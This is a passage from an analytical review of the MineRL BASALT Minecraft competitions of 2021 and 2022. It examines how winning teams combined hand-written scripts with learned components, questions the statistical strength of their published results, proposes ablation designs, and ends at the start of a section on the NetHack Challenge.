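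NotYourRL left the reward model out and submitted agents trained only to imitate the demonstrations. The organizers still gave the team the prize for the most creative research. The failure isn't evidence against learning from human comparisons, because no human had made any comparisons for the team.

None of the top three teams used live human feedback, though the organizers had been ready to provide ten hours of it for each retrained entry. KAIROS had people label images before training, and the other two relied on recorded demonstrations. The leading results therefore can't show whether comparisons or corrections from people would have worked better than demonstrations alone.

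### Did the outcome validate the design?

Shah and colleagues write that the outcomes "validated the design" of the competition. They point out that the top three teams used very different techniques and that each did well on a different task, which suggests that the tasks test different abilities.

The entries did vary, and a contest with strict rules might have excluded the winner. But different teams won different tasks, which is also what one would expect if teams had put their effort into task-specific solutions. Tasks that favoured general methods should produce entries that do well on all of them. The second- and third-placed entries, obsidian and NotYourRL, come closest to that, so they support the design better than the winner does.

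The house task had almost no effect on the ranking, which in practice depended on the other three tasks. Its scores run from −0.12 to 0.18, a range well within the uncertainty of a single rating. The retrospective acknowledges that nobody made much progress on it.

The organizers' prediction that scripts would not be enough held up better than KAIROS's win suggests. The team's mixture of scripts and learning scored about as well as the baseline on the cave, the pen and the house. The prediction failed only on the waterfall, but because scores were averaged across tasks, that was enough to decide first place.

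The lack of a reward function may also have pushed teams towards scripts. Entrants had no quick way to tell whether a change to their learning method had helped. The public leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable, and the final ranking looked completely different. A scripted pour is much easier to debug, since its author can watch one video and see whether the water came out. Only about five teams went beyond modifying or extending the baseline.

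The organizers later became more cautious about what a leaderboard can show. Milani and colleagues write in the 2022 retrospective that there is usually some way to place high in contests of this kind without meaningfully following the intent. They kept the open rules, which are easier to enforce, and rewarded interesting research with separate prizes.

### Disclosing what went into an agent

The organizers also wanted researchers to use BASALT as a permanent benchmark. One proposal at the launch was that papers should report how much task-specific feedback or data they used. The organizers didn't plan to require this. They expected nearly all papers to use only task-specific feedback, and thought readers could work out the amount from the description of the method. They also doubted that anyone would publish a solution built on special-case rules, since doing so would be embarrassing.

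Goecks and colleagues openly put "knowledge engineering" in their title. They reported what went into their agent in unusual detail, down to the share of labels in each category, so readers can see that KAIROS used a great deal of human labelling that obsidian did not.

However, a requirement to report only the data used would have missed the scripts. A hand-written routine for pouring water needs no demonstrations or labels, so by that measure it would look like a very efficient learner. A useful disclosure would also have to list which behaviours a person wrote, what triggers them, and how much of each test run they control.

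The benchmark rules that Milani and colleagues proposed in *BEDD* place some limits on method. Agents may see only the images, researchers may not modify the environment, and anyone who uses action shaping must apply it to every method they compare. The rules don't mention scripted behaviour.

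## Team KAIROS: a winning state machine and the experiment that took it apart

KAIROS won BASALT 2021 with an agent partly learned and partly written by hand. The team then asked people to compare it with a version with less learning and with one trained purely by behavior cloning. Both agents with handwritten scripts clearly beat the cloned one. But the experiment can't separate the value of the scripts from the value of the human labels that determined when the agent ran them.

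The team first tried to use learning for whole tasks. Goecks and colleagues blame the weak results of behavioural cloning on the small number of recordings, 40 to 80 per task. They also tried adversarial imitation, the discriminator-based approach behind the Hopper result, but found it impractical with image inputs and four days of training. They then used learning for moving around and recognizing places, and wrote most of the rest by hand.

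### The parts of the agent

The agent used an image classifier to recognize its surroundings. People labelled 81,888 frames from the demonstrations with twelve features, or with "none". A designer had picked the features to suit the program that would use them. Some describe scenery, such as a cave or an animal, and others describe an opportunity to act. For example, "at the top" means standing on a mountain facing a cliff, and "open space" means flat ground of about six blocks by six, enough for a small house or pen. The labels already contained some knowledge of how to do the tasks.

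"None" made up 54% of the labels, while "animals inside pen" made up 0.81%, or roughly 660 images. A classifier trained on raw frames could be right about half the time by always predicting "none". To prevent this, the team sampled class $i$ with weight $1 - N_i/M$, where $N_i$ is the number of labels in that class and $M$ is the total. If these weights are normalized to sum to one, "none" makes up about 4% of the training examples. Goecks and colleagues set aside a tenth of the images for testing but don't report the classifier's accuracy, so readers can't tell how often it triggered a script in the wrong place.

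The agent moved around using a navigation policy cloned from the demonstrations separately for each task. Before cloning, the team removed every action except movement from the recordings, as Shah and colleagues explain in their retrospective. The network therefore never had to learn the rare key presses that behavioural cloning handles badly.

A third part estimated the agent's position from its own actions. With heading $\theta_t$, the sum of all its turns so far, each frame of forward movement updates the estimate by

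$$x_{t+1} = x_t + d\cos\theta_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + d\sin\theta_t$$

where $d$ is 0.216 metres for walking, 0.281 for sprinting and 0.356 for sprinting while jumping. The agent also marked on this map where the classifier had detected things, so that it could return to animals it had passed and lead them to the pen. The method assumes flat ground, and the agent couldn't reliably tell when it was stuck. Five seconds of walking into a wall would add 21.6 metres of error. The navigation policy did not use the estimate, according to Watkins (2022), in *Learning Mobile Manipulation*, a doctoral thesis by one of the team's members.

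To build a pen or a house, the agent replayed a human player's recorded actions. A replay can't adjust to a slope, so the agent started one only when the classifier detected open space. Although this routine used human data, the agent learned nothing from it and couldn't build on different ground or change the design. The routine should therefore count as scripted when judging the learning method.

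A hand-written state machine decided which part was in control. It also had an emergency script for getting out of water.

### One waterfall, step by step

| What the agent does | Learned or written |
|---|---|
| Wanders through the hills looking for a high place | Learned from demonstrations |
| Recognizes that it is at the top of a mountain | Learned from labels |
| Stops wandering and begins the waterfall routine | Written |
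| Places blocks under itself or nearby to gain height | Written |
| Looks down, takes out the bucket and pours | Written |
| Walks forward, away from the water | Written |
| Turns around and throws the snowball | Written |

The learned parts chose the place, and the script did everything after that. Someone on the team knew that a longer drop makes a more impressive waterfall and wrote the extra blocks into the script, so the agent didn't have to discover this.

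The script took its picture of the waterfall without checking the view. The classifier had a label for a good view of a waterfall, but the team's list of steps doesn't use it. In *Columbia Engineering Students Win 1st Place in NeurIPS Minecraft Challenge* (Ocampo Young, 2022), team member David Watkins says the agent moved a fixed distance away before turning round.

The cave task was almost the reverse. The navigation policy searched, the classifier detected a cave, and the only scripted action in the normal sequence was throwing the snowball. KAIROS relied on its learned parts more in this task than in any other, and in the contest it scored about the same here as the organizers' cloned agent.

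### How the labels fitted the ten-hour limit

Under AIcrowd's rules, the contest's ten-hour limit on human feedback covered only feedback that people gave while an agent was training. It did not apply to these labels because KAIROS collected them beforehand.

Watkins told Ocampo Young that the team had gone through more than 200 videos and made 88,000 annotations by hand. That is somewhat more than the 81,888 images, perhaps because one image could have several labels. Labelling all the images in ten hours would have required more than two per second. At one per second, it would have taken almost 23 hours. The labelling tool advanced to the next frame after each key press, and neighbouring frames look alike, so a quick person may have kept up a high rate. Goecks and colleagues don't say how many hours the labelling took.

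The 30 MB file limit wouldn't have stopped the team either. The demonstrations were already on the organizers' machines, according to the forum answer in *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference?*, and the thirteen yes-or-no labels for each image take up only about 130 kilobytes in total. The contest measured and capped only live feedback, so the cap didn't cover the winning team's largest contribution of human feedback.

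### Four agents and 268 judgments

For their experiment, Goecks and colleagues compared four kinds of player.

| Name | How it moves | Classifier, scripts and state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Cloned navigation policy | Yes |
| Engineered | Random movement and camera commands | Yes |
| Behavioural cloning | One cloned policy for the whole task | No |
| Human | A person plays | No |

The team collected ten videos of each player on each task, 160 in all. Seven people filled in 268 forms, each comparing two videos of the same task. The raters chose which player had done the task better, which was faster and which seemed more human, and could answer "None". With four tasks and six pairings, each pairing got only about 11 comparisons per task. The videos were also blurry because the team enlarged the agent's 64-by-64 images. The contest's organizers had planned to show raters videos at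 normal resolution.

The team turned the answers into TrueSkill ratings. These are the ratings for doing the task best, with their standard deviations.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| Waterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
| Pen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 |
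| House | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |
| All tasks, as published | 20.30 ± 1.81 | 24.21 ± 1.46 | 25.49 ± 1.40 | 32.56 ± 1.85 |

Goecks and colleagues report that Hybrid's average is 5.3% higher than Engineered's and 25.6% higher than behavioural cloning's. These percentages mean very little because TrueSkill has no natural zero. The software starts every player at 25 by default, and if it started them at 100, the same 1.28-point gap between Hybrid and Engineered would be about 1.3%. The gap is more meaningful as a chance of winning. With the software's default settings, and leaving draws aside, Hybrid would beat Engineered in about 59% of matches.

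### How certain is the lead?

Taking the published uncertainties at face value, Hybrid's lead over Engineered is

$$\frac{25.49-24.21}{\sqrt{1.40^2+1.46^2}} = \frac{1.28}{2.02} \approx 0.6$$

combined standard deviations. That is well within what chance could produce. Its lead over behavioural cloning is about 2.3.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic. The ±1.40 for Hybrid is the plain average of its four uncertainties on the separate tasks. But when someone averages four ratings with independent errors, the errors partly cancel, and the uncertainty of the average falls to

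$$\frac{\sqrt{1.19^2+1.39^2+1.48^2+1.55^2}}{4} \approx 0.70$$

The same calculation gives 0.74 for Engineered. Hybrid then leads Engineered by about 1.3 combined standard deviations, which means roughly a 90% chance that Hybrid is really better, and it leads behavioural cloning by about 4.5. The right figures may lie between those of the two calculations, because the same seven people kept judging the same small set of videos and their errors may not be independent.

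By task, Hybrid leads Engineered by 0.85 on the cave, 3.37 on the waterfall and 2.93 on the pen, and trails by 2.00 on the house. None of these differences reaches two combined standard deviations, so the house result could easily be chance. If it is real, it must come from where the agents build, because both use the same building routine. An agent that moves at random tends to stay near its starting point, which in this task is the village where the house belongs. The cloned policy may have walked too far from it.

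More than half of Hybrid's total lead over behavioural cloning comes from the waterfall, the task that also decided the contest.

Surprisingly, the purely cloned agent, which the team had trained only to copy people, got the lowest average rating for human-like behaviour, 20.09. Engineered got 26.02 despite moving at random, and Hybrid got 26.94. Goecks and colleagues say the cloned agent rated low because it lacked the emergency script and could get stuck in water. KAIROS also won the contest's prize for the most human-like agent, but an agent can evidently seem more human because a person wrote a better script for it.

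### Better waterfalls than people?

Hybrid's rating on the waterfall task is 2.14 points higher than the human recordings' rating. In direct comparisons, raters preferred Hybrid's attempt 70% of the time and judged it faster 90% of the time.

This doesn't show that the agent had superhuman skill at making waterfalls. The human videos were chosen at random from the demonstrations, some of which don't complete the task. Goecks and colleagues write that the players were not always able or willing to do what the description asked. Players also spent longer looking for a good spot, and some recordings ran longer than the time an agent was allowed. Someone who wanted a beautiful picture might consider the extra time worthwhile.

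The sample is also tiny. The percentages are consistent with Hybrid winning seven of ten matches. If two players were equally good and never drew, a given player would still win at least seven of ten matches about 17% of the time.

### What the Engineered agent still learned

Engineered scores 3.91 points higher than behavioural cloning, and Hybrid scores another 1.28 points higher. Splitting Hybrid's advantage by simple subtraction would attribute 75% of the improvement to engineering and 25% to learning.

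The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of engineering, because the Engineered agent still uses the classifier, a neural network trained on 81,888 human-labelled images. The team replaced only the navigation policy. The 3.91 points therefore include whatever the classifier contributed, along with the contributions of the scripts, the state machine and the position estimate, and no agent in the experiment used the scripts without the human labels.

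The missing comparison matters because the team's members explain their success in a way the experiment can't test. Watkins told Ocampo Young that other teams had avoided human-generated data as much as possible, and that KAIROS's experience with such data had helped it win. If that's right, much of the win is a success for learning from human feedback. But the ratings are also consistent with the view that the scripted pour won the contest.

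Watkins's thesis gives one reason to think the classifier was important. In separate experiments, simulated robots moved through buildings using one network to choose their movements and another to decide whether they had arrived. Their success rate was 20 to 50 percentage points higher than when the movement policy decided when to stop. Watkins describes the KAIROS classifier as playing a similar role. But buildings are very different from Minecraft, and the robots had no scripts to trigger.

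In the cave task, however, Hybrid used the classifier and the cloned navigation policy with almost no scripting, and it beat behavioural cloning by only 0.82 points, about half a combined standard deviation. The classifier may have been most useful where it had a good script to trigger.

### An experiment that would separate them

The smallest useful experiment would have four agents: one with both the learned parts and the scripts, one with only the learned parts, one with only the scripts, and one with neither. The example below shows how it might look for the waterfall, using invented success rates.

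| | Without trained parts | With trained classifier and navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Without scripts | Random actions: 2% | Cloned policies for every stage: 6% |
| With scripts | Random walk, then pour after a fixed time: 18% | KAIROS's contest agent: 54% |

KAIROS tested only the agent in the bottom right. Behavioural cloning is a rough substitute for the top right, but it used one network for the whole task and no classifier. Engineered falls between the two bottom cells because it had a trained classifier but no trained navigation. The untested agent in the bottom left would have been the most informative. If that agent, which pours after a fixed time, had done nearly as well as the contest agent, the 82,000 labels would have contributed very little to the waterfall result.

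A fuller version would test the learned parts separately.

| Part | In the contest agent | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Cloned policy | Random movement |
| Deciding when to act | Classifier trained on labels | Fixed timer |
| Pouring, building and taking the picture | Scripts | Policies cloned from those moments in the recordings |

The possible combinations give eight agents, and the team tested two of them. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so keeping 11 comparisons per pair on each of four tasks would take 1,232 forms. For the waterfall task, it would be less work to run each agent 50 times and have a person record whether it made a waterfall. This would give success rates that don't depend on which other agents are in the comparison, though it wouldn't measure beauty.

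Comparing the cloned policy with random movement may exaggerate how much the policy added, because random movement is a poor way to explore. A programmer could have written a walker that goes straight ahead and turns when the classifier detects a wall or water. If that did as well as the cloned policy, the team could have removed the learned navigation without hurting performance.

### Why there is no clean percentage

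Even the complete experiment wouldn't give a single figure for how much learning contributed to the result. In the invented example, the trained parts raise the chance of reaching and recognizing a good spot from 20% to 60%, and the scripts raise the chance of completing the task there from 10% to 90%. Multiplying the two chances gives the four success rates.

Going from 2% to 54% is a gain of 52 percentage points. If the team adds the trained parts first, they contribute 4 points, and the scripts then contribute 48. If it adds the scripts first, they contribute 16 points, and the trained parts contribute 36. Learning therefore accounts for either 8% or 69% of the same improvement, depending only on the order. The reason is that the two parts help each other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and measure it as

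$$54 - 18 - 6 + 2 = 32$$

So 32 of the 52 points appear only when the agent has both parts.

One way to divide the credit is to average over the two orders, which gives learning 20 points and scripts 32. This splits the interaction equally between them, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing about the agent makes it the correct one.

Another option is to use ratios. In this example, the trained parts always triple the success rate and the scripts always multiply it by nine, in either order. This works only because the two stages are independent. In KAIROS's agent, the script's success depends on whether the classifier starts it in a suitable place, and the classifier has no effect without another behaviour for it to start.

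A further difficulty is that a gap in TrueSkill ratings is neither a difference nor a ratio of success rates. Publishing the results for every combination would be most useful. Readers could then see, for example, that the scripts are nearly useless without a good trigger, which a percentage would not show.

### What the team concluded

Goecks and colleagues conclude that combining human knowledge with learning has an advantage over end-to-end learning when experts understand the parts of a task and human data are scarce. This is sensible advice for someone who wants an agent to build a waterfall and has a few dozen recordings, and the ratings support it.

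The evidence for a general advantage over end-to-end learning is much weaker, because the experiment tested only one end-to-end method, plain behavioural cloning. In the contest, team obsidian trained agents on the same recordings without extra labels and outscored KAIROS on the cave and pen tasks.

The conclusion also fits poorly with the purpose of BASALT. The organizers wanted methods for tasks that people can't specify well, while the team's advice applies to tasks whose steps people understand. The waterfall task fits both descriptions, so KAIROS's win supports the team's advice but doesn't show that the contest found the kind of method its organizers wanted.

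The organizers' definition of feedback doesn't clearly exclude scripts. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues define feedback as any information about the designer's intent. KAIROS's labels fit this definition, especially those for good views and good building sites. Taken literally, the definition also covers a script for pouring water, since the script conveys exactly what its author wants the agent to do.

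Watkins argues that the general design, a movement policy plus a classifier that recognizes when to do something else, can work in other domains. A new task could test that claim. The team could reuse its training programs for the classifier and the navigation policy, but it would need new recordings and probably new labels, and it would have to write another script.

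## BASALT 2022: pretrained policies, and a winner with scripted building

The 2022 contest kept the four tasks and still allowed scripts, but every team started with a policy that could already play Minecraft to some extent. The winning team, GoUp, used this policy for movement and scripted the building steps by hand. KAIROS, which had won in 2021 with a state machine, switched to learning from human preferences, as the organizers had hoped teams would. It finished slightly below the behavioral cloning baseline that every team received.

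### Learning to play from online video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe how OpenAI trained the supplied policy. People have posted a vast amount of Minecraft video online, but behavioural cloning can't use it directly, because a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to play with recording software running. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action a player took at each moment. This is easier than choosing actions, because the network can look at what happened next. If the inventory window opens in the following frame, for example, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key. Formally, the network estimates

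$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \quad\text{whereas a policy has to estimate}\quad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at moment $t$, the $o$'s are the images on screen, and $T$ is the last frame of the clip. The network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly in recordings it had not seen. OpenAI then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a large policy to predict the labelled actions.

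Without further training, this policy chops trees, swims, hunts animals and finds villages. It makes a crafting table about once every five hours of play, while the contractors made more than five an hour. It also learned to climb by jumping and placing a block under itself, much like the climbing step KAIROS scripted for its waterfall in 2021.

VPT makes it harder to say where an agent's skill comes from. The policy learned to swim and climb from videos of players who weren't demonstrating BASALT tasks such as making a scenic waterfall, so these skills were neither hand-engineered nor learned from feedback on the task. Training the policy took about nine days on 720 GPUs, roughly 1,600 times the GPU time that BASALT allowed its entrants. Most of the learning in a 2022 entry could have happened before the contest began.

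A side contest for beginners shows how well an entrant could do without improving on the supplied models. The goal was to make a diamond shovel, and an agent's score was its best result in 20 episodes. One of the supplied models, which OpenAI had trained further with a programmed reward, found diamonds in about 20% of runs. If its runs are independent, an entrant who submitted it unchanged would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one diamond.

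All teams had the same models, so access to VPT can't explain why one team beat another, but it makes the absolute level of performance hard to interpret. The final ranking included a random agent (−1.35) and the organizers' baseline (−0.32), which was VPT fine-tuned on recordings of the four tasks. It did not include VPT without fine-tuning, so the ranking doesn't show how much of the gap came from the task recordings and how much from the online videos.

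Pretraining also changed what separated the entries. Milani and colleagues report in their retrospective that all the agents could now get around and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. VPT provided the ability to get around, which is the hardest part of the task to script, so teams were left to compete on building, which is much easier to script.

### What changed in the rules

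The organizers wanted, but did not require, teams to fine-tune pretrained models using human feedback, the aim stated in the title of their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*. The official rules, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, expressly allowed domain knowledge, including "hardcoded rules to move the player around" and computer vision to detect objects.

The rules kept the 2021 limits of four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback. Teams could upload no more than 30 MB of their own data and models, excluding VPT and the organizers' recordings. Other public models counted towards the limit and were allowed only if they had not been trained on Minecraft.

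The controls changed more. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* explains that agents now had to play through the same interface as people. They saw only the screen, and to craft something they had to open the inventory and move items with the mouse. This made scripts harder to write, because a script could no longer read a list of what the agent was carrying, and a small error in the camera angle could put a block in the wrong place. The new interface also made learning harder. Baker and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably with these controls, which is partly why the organizers supplied VPT.

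### GoUp: detectors, a state machine and building macros

GoUp, a team from the Chinese company NetEase, noticed that in all four tasks the player walks around, finds a suitable target, and then does something there. The team fine-tuned VPT on the recordings of people looking for caves and used it for the walking. To recognize targets, the team trained detectors on images its members had labelled by hand.

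| What the detector looks for | Labelled images | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 | Cave |
| Flat ground | 10,000 | Pen and house |
| Animals | 4,000 | Pen |
| Mountain tops | 1,750 | Waterfall |

That is about 26,000 images, less than a third of what KAIROS had labelled in 2021. As in the KAIROS agent, a state machine switched between the components.

Scripts did much of the work of building the house. When the detector found flat ground, a script checked the result by taking a few actions and measuring how the image changed. If the ground was uneven, the script dug or placed blocks to level it, and if that failed, the agent walked on and looked for another site. The agent then built the house with macros, fixed sequences of actions for making pillars, walls and doors. Between macros, the program used the image to work out which stage of building it had reached. It also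 corrected the agent's orientation with a Hough transform, a standard technique for finding straight lines in an image.

KAIROS built its 2021 house by replaying a person's recorded actions, so it couldn't adjust when something went wrong. GoUp's scripts checked their own progress, which is probably much of the reason they worked better. This improvement came from engineering rather than from anything the agent learned from feedback.

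### UniTeam: copying from the closest recording

UniTeam came second with a method that needed no training on the tasks at all. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, explain how it works. VPT turns what the agent has just seen into a list of numbers, $e_t$. The program has already done the same for every moment $i$ in a set of human recordings, and it looks for the closest match:

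$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert e_t - e_i \rVert_1$$

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The agent then copies what the person did from moment $i^*$ onwards. It searches again after 128 steps (6.4 seconds), or earlier if its situation drifts too far from the recording.

This approach may help with the rare key press that ends an episode, because an agent in a cave will tend to match recordings of people in caves, and those people were about to press Escape. It should work less well for building, where copying someone's mouse movements from a slightly different position puts the blocks in the wrong place.

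The procedure has no rules about caves or houses, and a user can apply it to a new task by supplying different recordings. If it works, it is much better evidence for a method than GoUp's building macros.

### voggite: a script as memory

voggite, which came third, was largely the work of one doctoral student. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, argues that the baseline agent failed because VPT remembers only the last 6.4 seconds. In the waterfall task, an agent should climb before it pours the water and climb down afterwards. The only visible sign of which stage it has reached is whether a small picture of a bucket is full, so a policy with a short memory can easily get confused.

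Ishida's solution was to detect the "use" action, which empties a bucket or places a block. In the waterfall task, this action triggered a fixed ending in which the agent turned 180 degrees, moved backwards for five seconds and ended the episode. In the pen and house tasks, it made the agent less likely to move and more likely to keep placing blocks. These rules acted as a one-bit memory of whether the agent had started building. In 2021, obsidian's agent learned something similar from the recordings because its policy had a longer memory. Ishida wrote that voggite's rules were hard-coded because of the deadline and hoped to replace them with learned ones.

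voggite also improved the training itself. It gave rare actions more weight, and it computed VPT's encodings of the recordings in advance so that only a small network needed training.

### GoUp's lead, task by task

The organizers asked 65 online workers to compare pairs of videos and collected 3,049 usable judgments. They also recorded two human experts, both from the organizing team, doing the tasks in the same worlds. These are the normalized TrueSkill scores.

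| Task | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | KAIROS | Baseline | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.35 | −0.43 | 1.94 and 2.52 |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | −0.10 | 0.43 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 1.94 and 2.42 |
| Pen | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.41 | −0.19 | 2.52 and 2.46 |
| House | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.18 | −0.36 | −0.42 | 2.28 and 2.34 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.36 | −0.32 | 2.17 and 2.43 |

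Normalizing the scores over a pool that included the humans pushed most teams' scores below zero. GoUp's 0.73 therefore can't be compared with the winning score of 0.67 in 2021.

GoUp led the next-best team by 1.07 on the house, 0.78 on the waterfall and 0.26 on the pen, and trailed UniTeam by 0.25 on the cave. These margins are roughly what we would expect if scripts produced the lead, since the house and the waterfall are the easiest of the four tasks to script once an agent has found a good site. On the cave and pen tasks alone, GoUp and UniTeam are nearly tied, averaging 0.295 and 0.29.

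With only four tasks, though, the two most scriptable would have the two largest leads one time in six even if scripting had no effect. The leads also depend on how badly everyone else did. Comparing GoUp with the baseline avoids that problem and gives a similar pattern, with gains of 1.53 on the house, 1.44 on the waterfall, 0.74 on the cave and 0.47 on the pen.

The other possible explanation, GoUp's labelled images, fits the scores less well. The team labelled as many images for caves as for flat ground, and far fewer for mountain tops. If the labels had produced GoUp's lead, they should have helped at least as much on the cave task as on the waterfall task, but GoUp lost the cave task to a team that copied recordings. In *BEDD*, Milani and colleagues found that judges thought GoUp's agent searched sensibly and reached places likely to have caves but still struggled to find them, and suggest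 that its cave detector was the weak point. The detectors probably still mattered on the other tasks, since a wall-building macro is useless on a hillside. Measuring how much they mattered would require an ablation, and the retrospective reports none for GoUp.

GoUp has a stronger claim to the best agent than KAIROS had in 2021. It came first on three tasks and second on the fourth, so its win doesn't depend on one outstanding result. Its agent was still far from human level. Even on the waterfall, its best task, it scored 0.73 below the weaker of the two humans.

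### What second and third place say about methods

UniTeam and the baseline are useful to compare because both combined VPT with human recordings of the tasks and differed mainly in how they used them. UniTeam scored higher on all four tasks, by 0.99 on the cave, 0.46 on the house, 0.21 on the pen and 0.13 on the waterfall.

Later experiments support the cave result. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024) compared the search method with three sizes of fine-tuned VPT, all using the same 100 recordings. The search agent found a cave in 43% of attempts, and the fine-tuned models in 24–33%. In the 2023 paper, the figures were 40% and 15–30%. The largest model was the best of the three in the earlier paper and the worst in the later one, so the differences between the fine-tuned models are mostly noise. The search agent, however,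 found caves more often than all three in both papers.

However, both experiments changed the task. The researchers disabled the Escape key and counted an attempt as a success if an image classifier detected that the agent was in a cave for more than five seconds. This tests whether an agent can reach a cave but not whether it stops at the right time, which the contest also required.

The 2024 paper also says that the search method beat all other agents "except purely scripted agents". This misdescribes GoUp, the only team that finished above the search method, because GoUp used a fine-tuned VPT and four kinds of trained detector. No leading entry consisted only of scripts, so the contest doesn't show that scripts alone can beat a learning method.

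The voggite result is harder to interpret. Ishida concludes that dividing a task into stages is essential for coherent behaviour and says the improvement over the baseline demonstrates the benefit. But voggite gained 0.64 over the baseline on the cave, where it had no stages or triggers, and 0.66 on the waterfall, where it had a scripted ending. It gained 0.24 on the house and nothing on the pen, although both used triggers. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from the changes to training, which required no knowledge of caves. The triggers may still have helped with the waterfall, but confirming that would require testing a version without them.

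### KAIROS follows the organizers' intent

In 2022, KAIROS dropped its state machine and extended IQ-Learn, which obsidian had used in 2021, with VPT and human preferences. The agent practised in the game, and the team trained a reward model on people's comparisons of its attempts. It then trained the agent to both imitate the recordings and increase the predicted reward. Further penalties kept the policy close to the recordings and prevented it from changing too much in one step.

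KAIROS's approach was very close to what the organizers had asked for, and it came ninth with a score of −0.36. It did better than the baseline on the cave and house tasks but worse on the waterfall and pen tasks, so the overall difference of 0.04 means little. Another team, KABasalt, also planned to learn a reward model from preferences and scored −0.38. That team spent much of its effort getting VPT to work with existing reinforcement learning software.

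These scores are weak evidence against learning from preferences. Ten hours of live feedback comes to two and a half hours per task, and four days on one old GPU is very little time for reinforcement learning with a large model. More importantly, nobody knows how KAIROS's agent would have scored without the preferences. The preferences might have improved a method that was otherwise worse than the baseline, or made a good one worse. Under AIcrowd's rules, each team could enter only one agent in the final evaluation, so KAIROS couldn't have entered a version without preferences for comparison.

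### Do research prizes solve the problem?

Milani and colleagues use KAIROS as their example of the tension between a contest's intent and its metric. They had tried to ease that tension with research prizes instead of stricter rules. The three top-ranked teams received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000, and each of five advisers could award a $1,000 research prize.

UniTeam and KABasalt received two votes each, KAIROS received one, and GoUp received none. The prizes therefore recognized work that had not been rewarded in the ranking, and no one had to decide whether a wall macro was legal. UniTeam also did well in the ranking, which is a good sign because it means a general method could still place well.

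The prizes were a weak incentive. A vote was worth a seventh of the first-place prize, and the organizers also offered $100,000 for human-level performance on three of the four tasks, by any method. A team that cared about money had good reason to write scripts. KAIROS and KABasalt pursued preference learning anyway, but there is no way to tell whether the prizes influenced them.

The prizes are also poor evidence about which methods work. Each adviser read a description, watched a video and could look at the score. According to Milani and colleagues, the advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious approaches, even ones with relatively low scores. That is a reasonable way to choose promising ideas, but it can't show that a learning method improved an agent.

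AIcrowd had set a more useful standard in the announcement, which listed new negative results as possible winners, such as evidence that human corrections don't help, along with tested rules for how much human data a given level of performance requires. The organizers could have required such evidence for the prize and let finalists enter a second agent without the component they wanted credit for. Comparing KAIROS's −0.36 with its second agent's score would then have been informative whichever agent did better.

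Milani and colleagues instead recommend giving entrants several working baselines that follow the intent of the contest. This would probably have helped KABasalt more than prize money did. The baseline supplied in 2022 used only behavioural cloning, so a team that wanted to learn from preferences had to build most of the system itself, while a team that wanted to write scripts could start straight away.

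### BEDD: a permanent benchmark with GoUp in it

The organizers released the data from the 2022 contest as BEDD so researchers could keep using the tasks. It contains 361 hours of human recordings and all 3,049 comparisons, along with the judges' written reasons and their answers to more specific questions. A researcher can compare a new agent with stored videos of 17 others, including GoUp, the baseline and the two humans. This saves a lot of money, since the original judgments cost almost $15,000.

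BEDD's protocol doesn't mention scripts, but one of its rules could cover some of them. Researchers must apply any action shaping to every method they compare, and they are also asked to state such changes clearly. Milani and colleagues wrote the protocol partly because many claims to have solved the diamond task relied on built-in human knowledge. If a researcher adds a "build a wall" macro to the actions a policy can choose from, that looks like action shaping, so every rival method should get the macro too, which would make the comparison a fair test of the learning methods. If the researcher puts the same macro in a state machine outside the policy, the rule doesn't clearly apply. Extending the rule to any hand-written sequence of actions, wherever it sits in the program, would close this gap.

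The protocol also publishes the random seeds of the test worlds, eleven for each task, which makes results easier to compare. Entrants did not know the seeds during the contest, but anyone can now explore those worlds and write a script that walks straight to the cave. To show that an agent works in unfamiliar terrain, a researcher would also need to test it on new seeds.

BEDD's example training program is modelled on voggite's training method: it feeds VPT's encodings into a small policy trained by behavioral cloning. It includes neither voggite's triggers nor GoUp's macros, so the organizers kept the part of a leading entry that other researchers could reuse on a new task.

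Milani and colleagues presented BEDD again at a machine learning workshop in 2024, this time as a resource for AI systems that combine images and language. In their search experiments published that year, Malato and colleagues used some of BEDD's cave recordings but not its evaluation protocol. They replaced the human judges with a classifier and chose their own worlds. They say they tested only the cave task because it was the only one where they could reliably establish success. This excluded the waterfall and house tasks, where GoUp had its largest leads.

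## The NetHack Challenge: scripts and learning in open competition

The NetHack Challenge took place at NeurIPS 2021, the same year as the first BASALT contest. Agents tried to get a high score in a computer game, without human feedback. The contest is relevant here because scripts and learning agents competed openly in a rich game world, and the organizers reported how both did. The best script beat the best learning agent by a wide margin, and researchers later used that script to teach neural networks.

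### One contest, four rankings

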